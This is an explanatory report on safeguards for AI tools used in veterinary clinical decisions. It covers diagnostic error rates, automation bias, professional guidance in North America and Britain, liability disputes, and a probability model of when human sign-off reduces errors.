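# Safeguards for AI-assisted clinical decisions: human sign-off, error monitoring, informed consent, access limits and cybersecurity

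## AI tools in the clinic, their errors and the five safeguards

Veterinary clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read radiographs and microscope slides, suggest diagnoses and write up consultations. These tools make mistakes, and acting on one can harm an animal. Clinics have five main safeguards against this. Human sign-off requires a qualified clinician to review and approve each output before anyone acts on or files it. Error monitoring means logging the tool's mistakes and reporting them to the vendor, the company that sells or maintains it. A clinic can also seek fuller consent from the animal's owner, restrict the tool to named staff and add cybersecurity measures. Hospitals for people use much the same safeguards and provide some of the better evidence, but differences in veterinary practice affect how well each one can work.

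*First, do no harm* (Cohen and Gordon, 2022) uses the example of a dog with a tumour of the anal sac, a gland beside the anus, to illustrate what fully automated reading of radiographs (X-ray images) would involve. Before removing the tumour, the vet takes chest radiographs to check whether it has spread to the lungs and sends them to an AI reader. The tool might report nodules, small round spots that can mean the cancer has spread, when the lungs are clean. The owner may then call off an operation that would have helped, or choose euthanasia. If the tool instead misses nodules that are there, the dog goes through surgery, and the owner pays for it, while the disease in the lungs goes untreated.

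The five safeguards apply at different stages. Informed consent comes before the images leave the clinic, when the owner can learn that software will read them and ask for a radiologist instead. Access limits determine who uploads the study, and so whether that person would notice that the dog lay crooked on the table. Cybersecurity protects the file on its way to the vendor's server and back, when an attacker could steal or alter it, or disable the service on the morning of surgery. Sign-off happens when the report arrives and the vet looks at the images before accepting it. This is usually the last safeguard that can help this dog. Error monitoring starts later, if a scan or a tissue sample shows that the report was wrong, so any benefit is to future patients.

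### The tools and how they go wrong

Most image readers use a convolutional neural network, which Heinlein (2026), in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making*, describes as a stack of filters. Early layers detect shapes and outlines, later ones detect the orientation of the image and the body cavity, and the last ones detect fine detail such as a particular organ or, on a slide, the structure of a cell. Developers train the network on normal and abnormal examples, so it tends to perform poorly on kinds of cases that had few examples. In *The future is here*, Jackson (2026) describes a colleague in British practice whose radiograph software was good at detecting cruciate ligament disease in the knees of labradors, but noticeably worse with French bulldogs. The colleague questioned the supplier and found that the training data lacked these smaller,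 less standard breeds.

Jackson, who chaired the British Veterinary Association's working group on AI, also came across a machine that reads ear swabs for bacteria and yeasts. For a few weeks he checked the slides himself. When the slide was well prepared and the machine had analysed the right part of it, he usually agreed with the report, "but not always". These anecdotes give no error rate, but they show that errors can come from what the developer left out of the training data or from what the clinic feeds into the machine.

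Text-generating decision aids use large language models to answer questions in fluent prose. A vet can ask one for possible diagnoses, a summary of the literature or an explanation to give the owner. According to the veterinary ethicist Eryol (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making*, their typical fault is reasoning that sounds plausible but has no support. A ranked list of diagnoses may also narrow the vet's search and make unlisted diagnoses harder to think of. Eryol presents these as risks that still need testing in clinics.

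An AI scribe records the consultation and drafts the clinical note. The evidence on scribe errors comes mostly from human medicine. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 article on scribes in clinical practice, sorts the errors into fabrications (an examination that never took place, a diagnosis nobody made), omissions, and remarks that the software misinterpreted because it lacked context. A scribe also captures only what is audible. Vets do much of their examination by touch, and a lump that the vet feels but does not mention will not reach the note. Omission seems to be the most common error. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 test of six scribes for primary care doctors, all six left something out at least once. Omissions are hard to notice because AI-drafted notes read fluently. *For the record*, a 2026 review covering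 dentistry and wider healthcare, warns that these notes can contain omissions and inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

In Utrecht University's *If you use it well, it's a teammate*, a representative of the veterinary scribe vendor CoVet says that vets correct or add something in 2% of reports. This figure includes only the mistakes that a vet noticed and fixed, so it would be just as low if vets hardly read the drafts.

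### How many clinics use them

The most recent North American figures come from Digitail's *The State of AI in Veterinary Medicine* (2026). Digitail sells practice software with a built-in AI assistant. The American Animal Hospital Association administered the survey in July and August 2026. Of 1,730 veterinary professionals in the United States and Canada, 83.7% reported using AI, up from 39.2% in 2024. Record-writing tools were by far the most common, and 71.2% of respondents in general practice reported using them. Tools that interpret radiographs, laboratory samples or cells were less common, and users were less satisfied with them.

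Instinct's *The State of General Practice Veterinary Care, 2026 Edition* (2026) gives much lower numbers. Its survey of 763 people found that 48% of practices used AI in some form, 33% used it for scribing or records, and 13% used it for diagnostic interpretation. Instinct published in February, so timing may explain part of the gap, and question wording perhaps more. Both companies sell AI tools and benefit if adoption looks universal, so the exact percentages deserve caution. The finding that practices use AI far more for paperwork than for diagnosis is more reliable, because it appears in both surveys. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern among doctors. Over 80% of its 1,692 respondents used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries.

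British figures from spring 2025 differ from Digitail's. *1 in 5 vets is already using artificial intelligence in daily work* (2025), a British Veterinary Association (BVA) release, reported that 21% of vets used AI, most commonly for radiography (44%), followed by laboratory diagnostics (27%). These figures are more than a year older than Digitail's and may well be out of date.

Safeguards have not kept pace with use. Nearly a third of Digitail's respondents had no usage guidelines, no staff training, no named person in charge of AI and no formal review of tools, though accuracy was the respondents' biggest worry, cited by 67.4%. In BVA's *Views from our members*, 82% of the British vets surveyed named incorrect use without follow-up checks as a risk, and 68% named an overreliance that undermines human skills.

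### Counting the errors

A false positive is a report of disease in a patient who does not have it, and a false negative is a report of no disease in a patient who does. Counting either requires comparing the AI tool's output with a reference standard, a better test such as CT (a cross-sectional X-ray scan), histopathology (examination of tissue under a microscope) or follow-up over time.

Heinlein gives counts from a 2023 experiment in which Pomerantz and colleagues ran a commercial AI reader on chest radiographs from 56 dogs with lung nodules or masses confirmed by other tests, and on 32 sets of normal radiographs.

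| | Nodules present | Nodules absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports nodules | 31 true positives (TP) | 2 false positives (FP) | 33 |
| Tool reports none | 25 false negatives (FN) | 30 true negatives (TN) | 55 |
| Total | 56 | 32 | 88 |

Four measures follow from the table.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In this sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased patients the tool flags | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 31 ÷ 56 = 55.4% |
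| Specificity | Share of healthy patients the tool clears | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 30 ÷ 32 = 93.75% |
| Positive predictive value | Chance that a positive result is right | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 31 ÷ 33 = 93.9% |
| Negative predictive value | Chance that a negative result is right | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 30 ÷ 55 = 54.5% |

With the dog on the table, the vet needs the predictive values, and these do not carry over from one group of patients to another. They depend on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, then

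positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

In the experiment *p* was 64% because the researchers chose the dogs that way. Suppose that in an ordinary clinic 10% of the dogs that come for a chest check before surgery have nodules. Out of 1,000 such dogs, the tool flags 55 of the 100 with nodules and misses 45. It clears 844 of the 900 without nodules and wrongly flags 56. A report of nodules is now right only half the time, even though the software and its sensitivity and specificity are the same. A clear report is right 95% of the time, but 90% of these dogs have no nodules anyway.

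The specificity estimate comes from 32 healthy dogs. One more false positive among them would have lowered the predictive value of a nodule report from about 50% to about 40% in the clinic where 10% of dogs have nodules.

Although the tool recognised normal films more reliably than abnormal ones, its reports are more useful to a vet for confirming nodules than for ruling them out. A report of nodules multiplies the odds that the dog has them by about nine, while a clear report only halves those odds because the tool misses so many nodules. Heinlein concludes the opposite from the figures, that the tool has a greater propensity to rule out disease than to confirm it.

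### Automation bias

A wrong report does harm when someone believes it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of clinical reasoning in human medicine, traces the idea to research on aviation. A vet who has read the word "nodules" may look again at the dog's radiographs and mistake a blood vessel seen end-on for a nodule, while one who has read "no abnormality" may look less carefully.

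Cohen and Gordon expect the bias to be worse where no specialist takes part, as is normal in general practice. The 2026 review also raises the concern that the fluent, assured language of text-generating tools conveys more confidence than their output deserves. The review calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### What each safeguard can reach

Sign-off should catch any output that the clinician can recognise as wrong. Digitail's *How to Use AI in Vet Med* (2026), a vendor's guide, tells the vet to confirm the drug, the dose, the side of the body and the plan in a dictated note, and to treat an AI reading of an image as a second opinion. Sign-off does not catch an error that the vet would have made unaided. A general practitioner who bought the software because no radiologist was available may also overlook a faint nodule that the software missed. Nor does sign-off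 help with results that no one reviews. Cohen and Gordon reproduce a scale of automation, adapted from the Canadian Association of Radiologists, and at one of its middle levels a vet looks only at positive or inconclusive studies, so a dog whose nodules the software missed would not have its images checked.

A log of errors protects later patients. It could have exposed the French bulldog problem sooner, and it can reveal drift, a change in a tool's accuracy over time as patients, equipment or the software itself change. But it holds only the errors someone discovers. A false positive that sends a dog for a CT scan is discovered quickly, while a false negative may be discovered months later, at another clinic, or not at all.

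Consent protects the owner's decision more than it protects the diagnosis. An owner who knows that software read the X-ray, and roughly how often it errs, can ask for a specialist's opinion before agreeing to something irreversible. *Artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine*, a news article from the American Veterinary Medical Association, reports that Cohen recommends obtaining consent before using AI in a decision. But consent doesn't make the tool more accurate, few owners could spot a false nodule, and a vet can't tell them the error rate if the vendor hasn't published it.

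Access limits deal with misuse. The AVMA article gives the example of applying an algorithm built on small-animal data to an ultrasound of a horse, which a trained user is less likely to do. But Jackson's colleague used the cruciate software for its stated purpose, so limiting who could use it would not have helped the French bulldogs.

Cybersecurity protects the owner's personal data and keeps records intact and available. Heinlein points out that AI tools rely on cloud storage, outside vendors and linked software, each of which gives an attacker another way in. Cybersecurity does not prevent a tool that is working as designed from making errors, such as reporting nodules in a healthy lung.

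### What sets veterinary care apart

The patient cannot describe its symptoms or refuse treatment, and the owner who decides on its behalf usually pays the bill directly. Eryol stresses that cost therefore shapes the decision, including which tests are done. The usual way to check a doubtful AI reading is to run a better test, but if the owner of the dog with the supposed nodules cannot afford a CT scan, the AI report may be the best evidence available.

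Cohen and Gordon propose a "Euthanasia Principle": before releasing an AI tool or relying on it, one should ask whether its output is defensible and validated well enough to be ethical when the decision that follows is to end the animal's life. Lung nodules that the software labels as metastases, an aggressive bone lesion and an obstructed gut can all lead to euthanasia or invasive treatment, depending on the prognosis and the owner's finances. Vets must often decide within a single visit, so they may have no second appointment in which to reconsider the diagnosis. Cohen and Gordon conclude that very few AI-assisted imaging diagnoses, if any, are low risk.

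Cohen and Gordon add that animals often get little or no follow-up, so there are fewer chances to catch a wrong diagnosis than in human medicine, and euthanasia removes most of those that remain. If a dog is euthanized because of lung nodules it didn't have, its record will still list lung cancer unless someone examines the body. They base this argument on how veterinary practice works and do not count the animals that died because of a wrong reading. The lack of follow-up would make such a count very hard to produce.

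Regulators do not test the tools before they reach the clinic either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over animal devices and can act against any that are misbranded or adulterated, but it does not require approval before sale. Companies that make only animal devices do not have to register with the agency and are exempt from its post-market reporting rules. The agency encourages vets and owners to report defects on Form FDA 1932a. In Canada, veterinary devices fall outside the Medical Devices Regulations, and a company that sells devices only for animals does not need an establishment licence, according to the law firm Smart & Biggar's page *Regulatory and IP considerations for veterinary drugs in Canada*. The FDA leaves it to the manufacturer or distributor to make sure that a device is safe and effective, so any independent check before use is up to the clinic that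 buys the tool.

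## What professional rules and guidance require

Veterinary AI tools face no testing before sale in North America, and Britain has no AI law specific to the veterinary sector, so most of the written expectations come from bodies that license or represent vets. Their documents indicate what a clinic may have to answer for when something goes wrong. None of these bodies compared error rates between clinics that did and did not follow its guidance, so the documents don't show whether the safeguards work.

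The documents also differ in force, because a licensing body can take away a vet's right to practise, whereas a professional association can only advise its members. Even the licensing bodies have mostly explained how existing duties apply to AI rather than written new ones, so a disciplinary case would probably concern a careless diagnosis or an inaccurate record to which the software contributed.

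### North America: regulating the user

The American Association of Veterinary State Boards (AAVSB) brings together the licensing authorities of 63 jurisdictions, including every US state and the ten Canadian provinces. AAVSB has no disciplinary power itself, but its member boards do, under the veterinary practice act of each state or province. AAVSB wrote *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025) for those boards. Its main point is that practice acts already cover AI, because they govern what vets do with their tools. AAVSB compares the software to a scalpel, since the law regulates how a vet cuts with one but not the blade itself.

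AAVSB also compares the use of AI tools to extralabel drug use, in which a vet uses a medicine in a way its label does not cover. The vet weighs the likely benefit against the uncertainty of a product that no regulator has approved for that use, and is accountable for the choice. On this view, the lack of premarket approval for AI tools adds to the vet's responsibility.

The paper covers five areas: unlicensed practice, standards of practice, medical records, data storage and confidentiality, and informed consent. It then rates seven uses of AI by risk.

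| Use of AI | AAVSB's risk rating |
|---|---|
| Scribe in a closed, secure system | Low |
| Scribe connected directly to an open AI system | High |
| Radiology service, with veterinarian review | Medium |
| Radiology service, without veterinarian review | High |
| Connected devices for herd surveillance | Low |
| Summary of medical records, with veterinarian review | Medium |
| List of possible diagnoses and treatment plan, without veterinarian review | High |

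AAVSB reasons that risk rises as human input falls and as data become less secure. It also raises unlicensed practice as a concern when nobody reviews the radiology output. Most practice acts restrict veterinary medicine to licence holders, and many forbid helping an unlicensed individual to practise. Software is not an individual, so AAVSB leaves the boards to consider whether such clauses could apply to a developer, or to a vet who lets a tool replace their judgement.

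AAVSB offers the ratings as illustrations and did not derive them from error counts. The ratings also do not account for how much depends on the AI's answer. If a vet has reviewed the AI report, a chest radiograph taken to decide whether a dog with cancer should have surgery gets the same medium rating as a routine film of a healthy dog. AAVSB recognises this difference only when discussing consent, noting that owners may feel differently about AI in the two cases.

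The drop from high to medium assumes that the reviewer can recognize the software's errors. AAVSB accepts that not every vet can. It says that a general practitioner with no training in reading MRI scans should not rely on AI to diagnose from them, and that a skilled expert should always be available to review questionable results. A clinic that bought the software because it had no radiologist will struggle to provide that expert.

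The paper tells vets to avoid devices that do not readily come with performance data, but it also acknowledges that veterinary AI companies do not typically report such data. Taken literally, this advice would keep many tools out of clinics. Ideally, a vet would have accuracy figures for each species, breed and abnormality, but AAVSB says these do not exist for AI. The vet is left to judge whether a finding is plausible, which is hardest in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

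Vets should be ready to justify agreeing or disagreeing with an AI output. The AAVSB likens disagreeing with one to disagreeing with a specialist, where the vet records the reasons and discusses them with the owner. It also warns that if consulting AI becomes normal practice, vets may fall below the standard of care either by not using it or by following it blindly.

Enforcement depends largely on complaints, so a board will rarely hear about an error that the animal's owner never discovers. Inspections could reveal poor practice earlier, but only about half of the boards in North America regulate veterinary facilities.

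Ontario's veterinary regulator, the College of Veterinarians of Ontario, published *Use of Medical Devices Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2024) a few months before AAVSB published its advice. The document is guidance rather than a binding standard, and the College says it is not intended as legal authority. It states that vets who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations, which presumably covers dismissing a correct warning as well as accepting a false one. The College also suggests questions for the vendor, including how the model performed when tested and how the vendor monitors it now. The document's principles come from Health Canada's guidance on devices for people.

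### Britain: a human in the loop

The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS) regulates vets in the United Kingdom. According to the terms of reference attached to RCVS's *Council Meeting* (2026), the College issues guidance on professional conduct, and a disciplinary committee set up under the Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 can suspend vets or remove them from the register. The Act regulates individual vets, as the British Veterinary Association noted in a response to government proposals for its reform. It gives the RCVS no comparable power over software companies.

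After a 2024 RCVS roundtable on AI, the college's chief executive, Lizzie Lockett, told MRCVSonline that there should always be a "human in the loop". The RCVS Standards Committee began work on advice in October 2025 and agreed the text in April 2026. According to RCVS's *Standards and Advice* (2026), the committee did not want to impose onerous new obligations on the profession, so it applied the existing Code of Professional Conduct, which does not mention AI. The advice therefore creates no new offence, but the Code's duties are binding. For example, a vet who files an AI-drafted note without reading it could breach the duty to keep accurate records.

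The RCVS's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice* says it would be inappropriate to "wholly delegate" clinical decisions to an AI tool. A person must take responsibility for each decision and maintain a connection with both the tool and its output. The word "wholly" leaves a lot of room for partial delegation. A vet who glances at an AI-generated radiograph report and clicks "approve" has not wholly delegated the decision, though the software has done nearly all the work.

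The advice is more demanding elsewhere. Vets should read AI output as critically as they would a research paper, asking whether the source is reliable, the data are sound and the result makes sense. They should check AI-drafted records manually and correct any errors at the time. If AI suggests a long list of possible diagnoses, vets should record only the relevant ones. They should also ask about a tool's scope and limitations, how it was trained, where it stores data and whether the developer can access them. If neither the vet nor the vendor can answer these questions, the vet should consider whether using the tool is compatible with the Code.

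The BVA, which represents vets but does not license them, adopted a policy position in December 2025 that distinguishes between two kinds of oversight. A human *in* the loop takes an active part throughout the process. A human *on* the loop supervises and intervenes when necessary, and the end user may see a result before anyone has checked it. The BVA wants a human in the loop wherever a task involves professional judgement, and would confine automation to administrative work and other clearly low-risk tasks.

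The BVA sorts tasks using a risk pyramid modelled on the European Union's AI Act. Uses that don't affect treatment are at the bottom, and systems that decide on an animal's care without a clinician intervening are at the top. The BVA says that AI should not make life-or-death decisions and that the vet should always have the final say. It also recommends that every veterinary workplace have an AI policy, with some way of monitoring AI's effects in the practice. It has since published its *Artificial Intelligence* toolkit to help members use AI safely.

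Specialists in veterinary imaging are stricter about who should oversee the AI. In a 2025 joint position statement, the American College of Veterinary Radiology and the European College of Veterinary Diagnostic Imaging called for a veterinarian in the loop, preferably a board-certified specialist. They also judged that commercial AI products for veterinary imaging did not meet the necessary standards of transparency, validation or safety. Radiologists have the expertise to make that judgement, but they also sell a service that competes with the software.

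### A draft framework for vendors

Most of this advice tells vets to ask vendors for information that vendors have no duty to provide. The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance is trying to fill that gap. The RCVS leads it with Digital Practice, a company that runs a communications platform for vets. According to the RCVS's *Transparency Alliance consults the veterinary professions on responsible AI framework*, the draft framework took 18 months, and practices, developers, regulators, educators and animal owners contributed to it. The alliance's *Framework Survey* also mentions professional indemnity insurers, who have an interest in what a vet knew about a tool before using it.

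The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* (2026), a working draft from June, lists 23 items that a vendor should disclose. For each one it gives the information expected, the reason it matters and a minimum expectation. Some items are basic, such as the tool's purpose, its current version and where it stores data. Others address known causes of error:

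- **Limitations.** The vendor should state what the tool must not be used for as prominently as what it is for.
- **Human oversight.** The vendor should describe design features that counter automation bias, including how the tool shows uncertainty and whether users can accept outputs automatically.
- **Updates.** The vendor should say whether a diagnostic tool's predictive ability has changed after an update.
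- **Training data.** The vendor should disclose gaps, such as heavy reliance on one breed, species or country.
- **Accuracy.** For a diagnostic tool, the vendor should report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, along with how common the disease was in the animals tested.

The last item would let a vet work out the predictive values for their own clinic, as in the lung nodule example.

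The amount of disclosure depends on the tool's risk band.

| Band | Tools covered | Items expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Administrative tools with no meaningful clinical influence, such as booking and reminders | 15 in full, 7 in lighter form; evidence base not required |
| Moderate | Tools that influence workflow or clinical records while a veterinary professional clearly makes the decision, such as scribes and decision support | 22 in full; evidence base in lighter form |
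| High | Tools that play a part in triage, diagnosis or treatment, and any tool able to act partly on its own | All 23 in full |

The vendor chooses the risk band and explains the choice, and the practice then checks whether it is appropriate. But the vendor gains from a lower band, and the practice may know little about the software. The definitions of the bands also overlap. The draft gives decision-support tools as an example of moderate risk, which would include a chatbot that suggests diagnoses, but the chatbot also influences diagnosis, which would make it high risk.

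Moving a tool from the moderate to the high band changes the requirement for only one of the 23 items, the evidence base, which covers peer-reviewed studies and independent review. The Alliance says the detail should increase with the band but does not specify by how much. For a tool that suggests diagnoses, independent evidence is arguably the item a clinic most needs in full detail.

The Alliance and AAVSB also differ on whether a vet's review lowers the risk rating. AAVSB rates each use of a tool, so radiology software drops from high risk to medium when a vet reviews its output. The Alliance rates the tool itself, so software that influences a diagnosis is in the high band even if a vet reviews every image. The Alliance's approach suits a disclosure scheme better because a vendor cannot know how carefully each customer will check the output.

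The consultation closed on 6 July 2026. The Alliance does not appear to have published the results or a final version, and the agenda for the RCVS council meeting on 3 September listed no decision on the framework. In its response to the consultation, the BVA (2026) rated the draft's clarity of purpose five out of five, called the level of detail "about right" and asked for no additions or cuts. It said it would encourage members to use the framework if it was equally satisfied with the final version.

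The BVA's main reservation was that developers might seem to be paying to "mark their own homework", so it wanted some independence between the companies seeking validation and the scheme's funders. Yet it fully supported every proposed use of the framework, including one certificate that developers would earn by auditing themselves and another that would require an external audit. Either certificate would confirm that the information was complete, not that the tool was accurate.

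Displaying the information, joining a register and seeking certification would all be voluntary. In its own policy, the BVA goes further and asks the RCVS and the Veterinary Medicines Directorate, the government agency that regulates animal medicines, to take responsibility for regulating veterinary AI tools.

### Who answers for an error

AAVSB says vets should know that errors arising from AI use "fall solely on them and the Veterinary Facility". In human medicine, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, instead published a framework on 29 October 2026 that divides responsibility among physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools.

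The case for AAVSB's position is that the vet, unlike the vendor, has examined the animal, knows its history, and can reject the AI report, order another test or send the images to a radiologist. Holding the vet responsible gives the vet a reason to take those steps and gives the owner someone identifiable to complain about. In comments about human medicine reported by Medical Brief, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warned that when several parties share responsibility, each can blame the others. He added that contracts between the parties may already have shifted the liability.

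The BVA also argues that if being a professional means accepting liability for one's expertise, the person carrying the risk should remain the decision-maker. On this view, a vet who wants the final say cannot shift blame to a vendor.

The AMA holds that doctors should not be expected to protect patients from AI-related harm when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). A doctor did not choose the training data and may not have chosen the product. The AMA's framework builds on its earlier guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should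 be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or other organisation requires the use of a particular tool, the AMA would make that organisation responsible for any resulting harmful errors. One of its examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the doctor may be unable to check what information the system used. The AMA had already called in 2025 for limits on doctors' liability for AI errors, and its members would benefit directly from such limits.

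Bettelheim also describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that illustrates the AMA's concern. The developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities was not held liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A requirement for human sign-off can therefore protect the vendor in court whether or not it protects the patient. Other courts may decide differently. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

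AAVSB and the AMA disagree partly because they are concerned with different consequences. AAVSB's members decide whether a vet keeps a licence and have no authority to discipline a software company, so they concentrate on the vet. The AMA is mostly concerned with lawsuits, in which a court can order a company to pay. A board could discipline a vet for failing to look at a radiograph, and a court could hold the vendor partly responsible for the same error.

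The remaining dispute is over errors that the user could not reasonably have caught. If an AI reader misses nodules in a dog's lungs that were plain to see, and the vet never opened the images, the vet is clearly at fault. If the nodules were too faint for a general practitioner to see, the threat of discipline would not have helped the vet see them. It could only have persuaded the vet to refer the case or avoid the tool, and that choice depends on knowing how often the tool misses nodules, which the vendor is best placed to measure and publish. AAVSB's position is persuasive for errors the vet could have caught, but the AMA has the better argument for errors the vet could not.

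The AMA's three-way division would need adapting for vets. In an independent practice, the vet who signs off the report may also own the business and have chosen the software, and so hold two of the three roles. An employed vet whose company requires a tool is in much the same position as a hospital doctor. The AAVSB also holds the facility responsible, but a board that does not regulate facilities may be able to discipline only the employee.

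The BVA holds vets responsible for decisions they make with AI, but it also says that ethical use requires accountability from AI providers, who must supply confidence scores, adequate explanations and external validation of their models. Its ethical concerns include "misassigned liability", or blaming people for decisions they did not make. Its remedy is to give the vet the final say, which works only if the vet has enough information to decide.

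### What the law asks of makers of human medical AI

Makers of AI for human patients have legal duties that veterinary vendors do not. In the United States, software that counts as a medical device is subject to FDA review according to its risk class. AAVSB warns that this review does not cover use in animals, even when a company sells the same product for humans and animals. As of November 2026, the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk.

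In the European Union, diagnostic software for human patients needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, usually after an outside body has assessed it. The AI Act classes software that needs such an assessment as high-risk and adds duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their start date, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Because the Medical Device Regulation covers only products for human use, software that reads dogs' radiographs does not become high-risk by this route.

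A few general laws may still apply to veterinary vendors. California's AB-2013, passed in 2024, requires companies to disclose the types and sources of data used to train generative AI. AAVSB points out that the law does not distinguish between applications, so it may cover veterinary scribes and chatbots. It would not require their makers to disclose how often the tools are wrong.

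## When human sign-off should reduce errors: the probability argument

Nearly all the professional guidance relies on a vet checking the software's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's independent data protection authority, warned in a 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. A reviewer can correct the tool's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Sign-off reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

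### A simple model

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and *o* the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs the reviewer lets through plus the right ones the reviewer spoils:

errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + *o*(1 − *e*).

Without review the error rate is *e*, so sign-off helps only if

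*c* × *e* > *o*(1 − *e*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool misreads 10% of 1,000 radiographs and the reviewing vet overturns 5% of its correct readings.

| | Vet corrects 80% of wrong readings | Vet corrects 40% of wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors before review | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the vet misses | 20 | 60 |
| Errors the vet introduces | 45 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 65 | 105 |

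If seeing the AI's answer before the images cuts *c* from 80% to 40%, the clinic ends up with more errors than the tool made alone.

When the software gets nine readings right for every one it gets wrong, review reduces errors only if *c*, the share of wrong readings the vet corrects, is more than nine times *o*, the share of right readings the vet overturns. The required ratio rises as the software gets more accurate. If the software got only 2% of readings wrong, and the vet still corrected 80% of those and overturned 5% of the correct ones, review would increase the errors in 1,000 readings from 20 to 53.

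The figure of 105 assumes that *o* stays at 5% when *c* falls, but a vet who defers to the software probably overturns fewer right readings as well. If *o* fell to 2%, 78 errors would remain. A vet who approved everything would leave the tool's 100 errors unchanged. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two quantities, calling *c* × *e* the opportunity and *o*(1 − *e*) the risk. On its non-clinical tasks, people with AI help did worse on the questions the AI got wrong and better on those it got right.

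Distrust has the opposite effect on *o*. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, who uses the term "automation neglect" for doctors giving an AI's output less weight than it deserves. According to the symposium report, this is why AI help did not, on average, make the radiologists in his study more accurate.

The inequality compares sign-off with letting the tool act alone, an option few clinics would consider. A vet who misreads 15% of radiographs unaided would make fewer errors with the tool, even in the case that leaves 105 errors.

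### Why reviewers miss the tool's errors

A second reader is most useful when it errs on different cases from the first. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) illustrate this in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* with an invented audit of 1,000 cases in human medicine. Only the unaided clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician is right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, so *c* is 80%. If the two sets of errors were independent, *c* would be about 90%, and both would be wrong in only about seven cases.

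Human and AI errors are likely to overlap because some cases are hard for anyone. Amoei and colleagues point out that breast lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI, and that a model trained on human writing may learn the errors people habitually make. They also cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

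Separate accuracy figures for the vet and the tool are not enough to work out how often both are wrong on the same case. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) sets out the general limits. Two checkers are both wrong at most as often as the better one is wrong and, unless their errors tend to fall on different cases, at least as often as the product of their error rates. If the tool is wrong on 10% of radiographs and the vet on 15%, these limits mean that both are wrong on between 1.5% and 10% of radiographs. The vet's *c* could therefore be anywhere from zero to 85%.

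A shortage of time also lowers *c*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) multiplies the number of outputs by the time a proper review takes and compares the result with the time reviewers have. A vet with half an hour to review 20 radiograph reports, at three minutes each, can review only half of them properly. If the vet approves the rest unchecked, a *c* of 80% falls to 40%. The vet also finds fewer mistakes, so the tool may appear to be improving. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, says that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly and rely on automation more under time pressure. Careful review also uses up some of the time that clinics often buy these tools to save.

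A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a wrong output. In slides on its white paper, AAVSB describes an invented case in which a Dr Smith relies solely on an AI reading of a Labrador's chest radiographs. The tool, whose training included only one case of cancer that had spread to the lungs, reports the radiographs as normal. Weeks later the dog turns out to have advanced lung cancer. AAVSB says a vet should have reviewed the output and offered the owner a specialist review. The vet's own review would have helped only if the vet could see the cancer on the radiographs.

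Reviewers' skill can also fade. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, considers pathologists who use AI to classify bone marrow cells. As the software takes over routine slides, they may get less practice and become less able to notice its mistakes. Their *c* would then fall even if the tool and the workload stayed the same.

### When errors differ in cost

The model counts every error equally, but a false report of nodules that leads to euthanasia is far worse than one that leads to a repeat radiograph. When sign-off leaves 105 errors, the vet has corrected 40 and introduced 45. If the corrected errors would have done, on average, more than 12.5% more harm than the new ones, sign-off reduces total harm even though it raises the number of errors. When *c* is 80%, sign-off can increase total harm even though it lowers the number of errors, if the vet mostly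 corrects trivial errors and introduces serious ones.

It therefore makes sense to estimate *c* and *o* separately for false positives and false negatives. For example, a vet may carefully check a report of nodules before cancelling surgery but only glance at a report of clear lungs.

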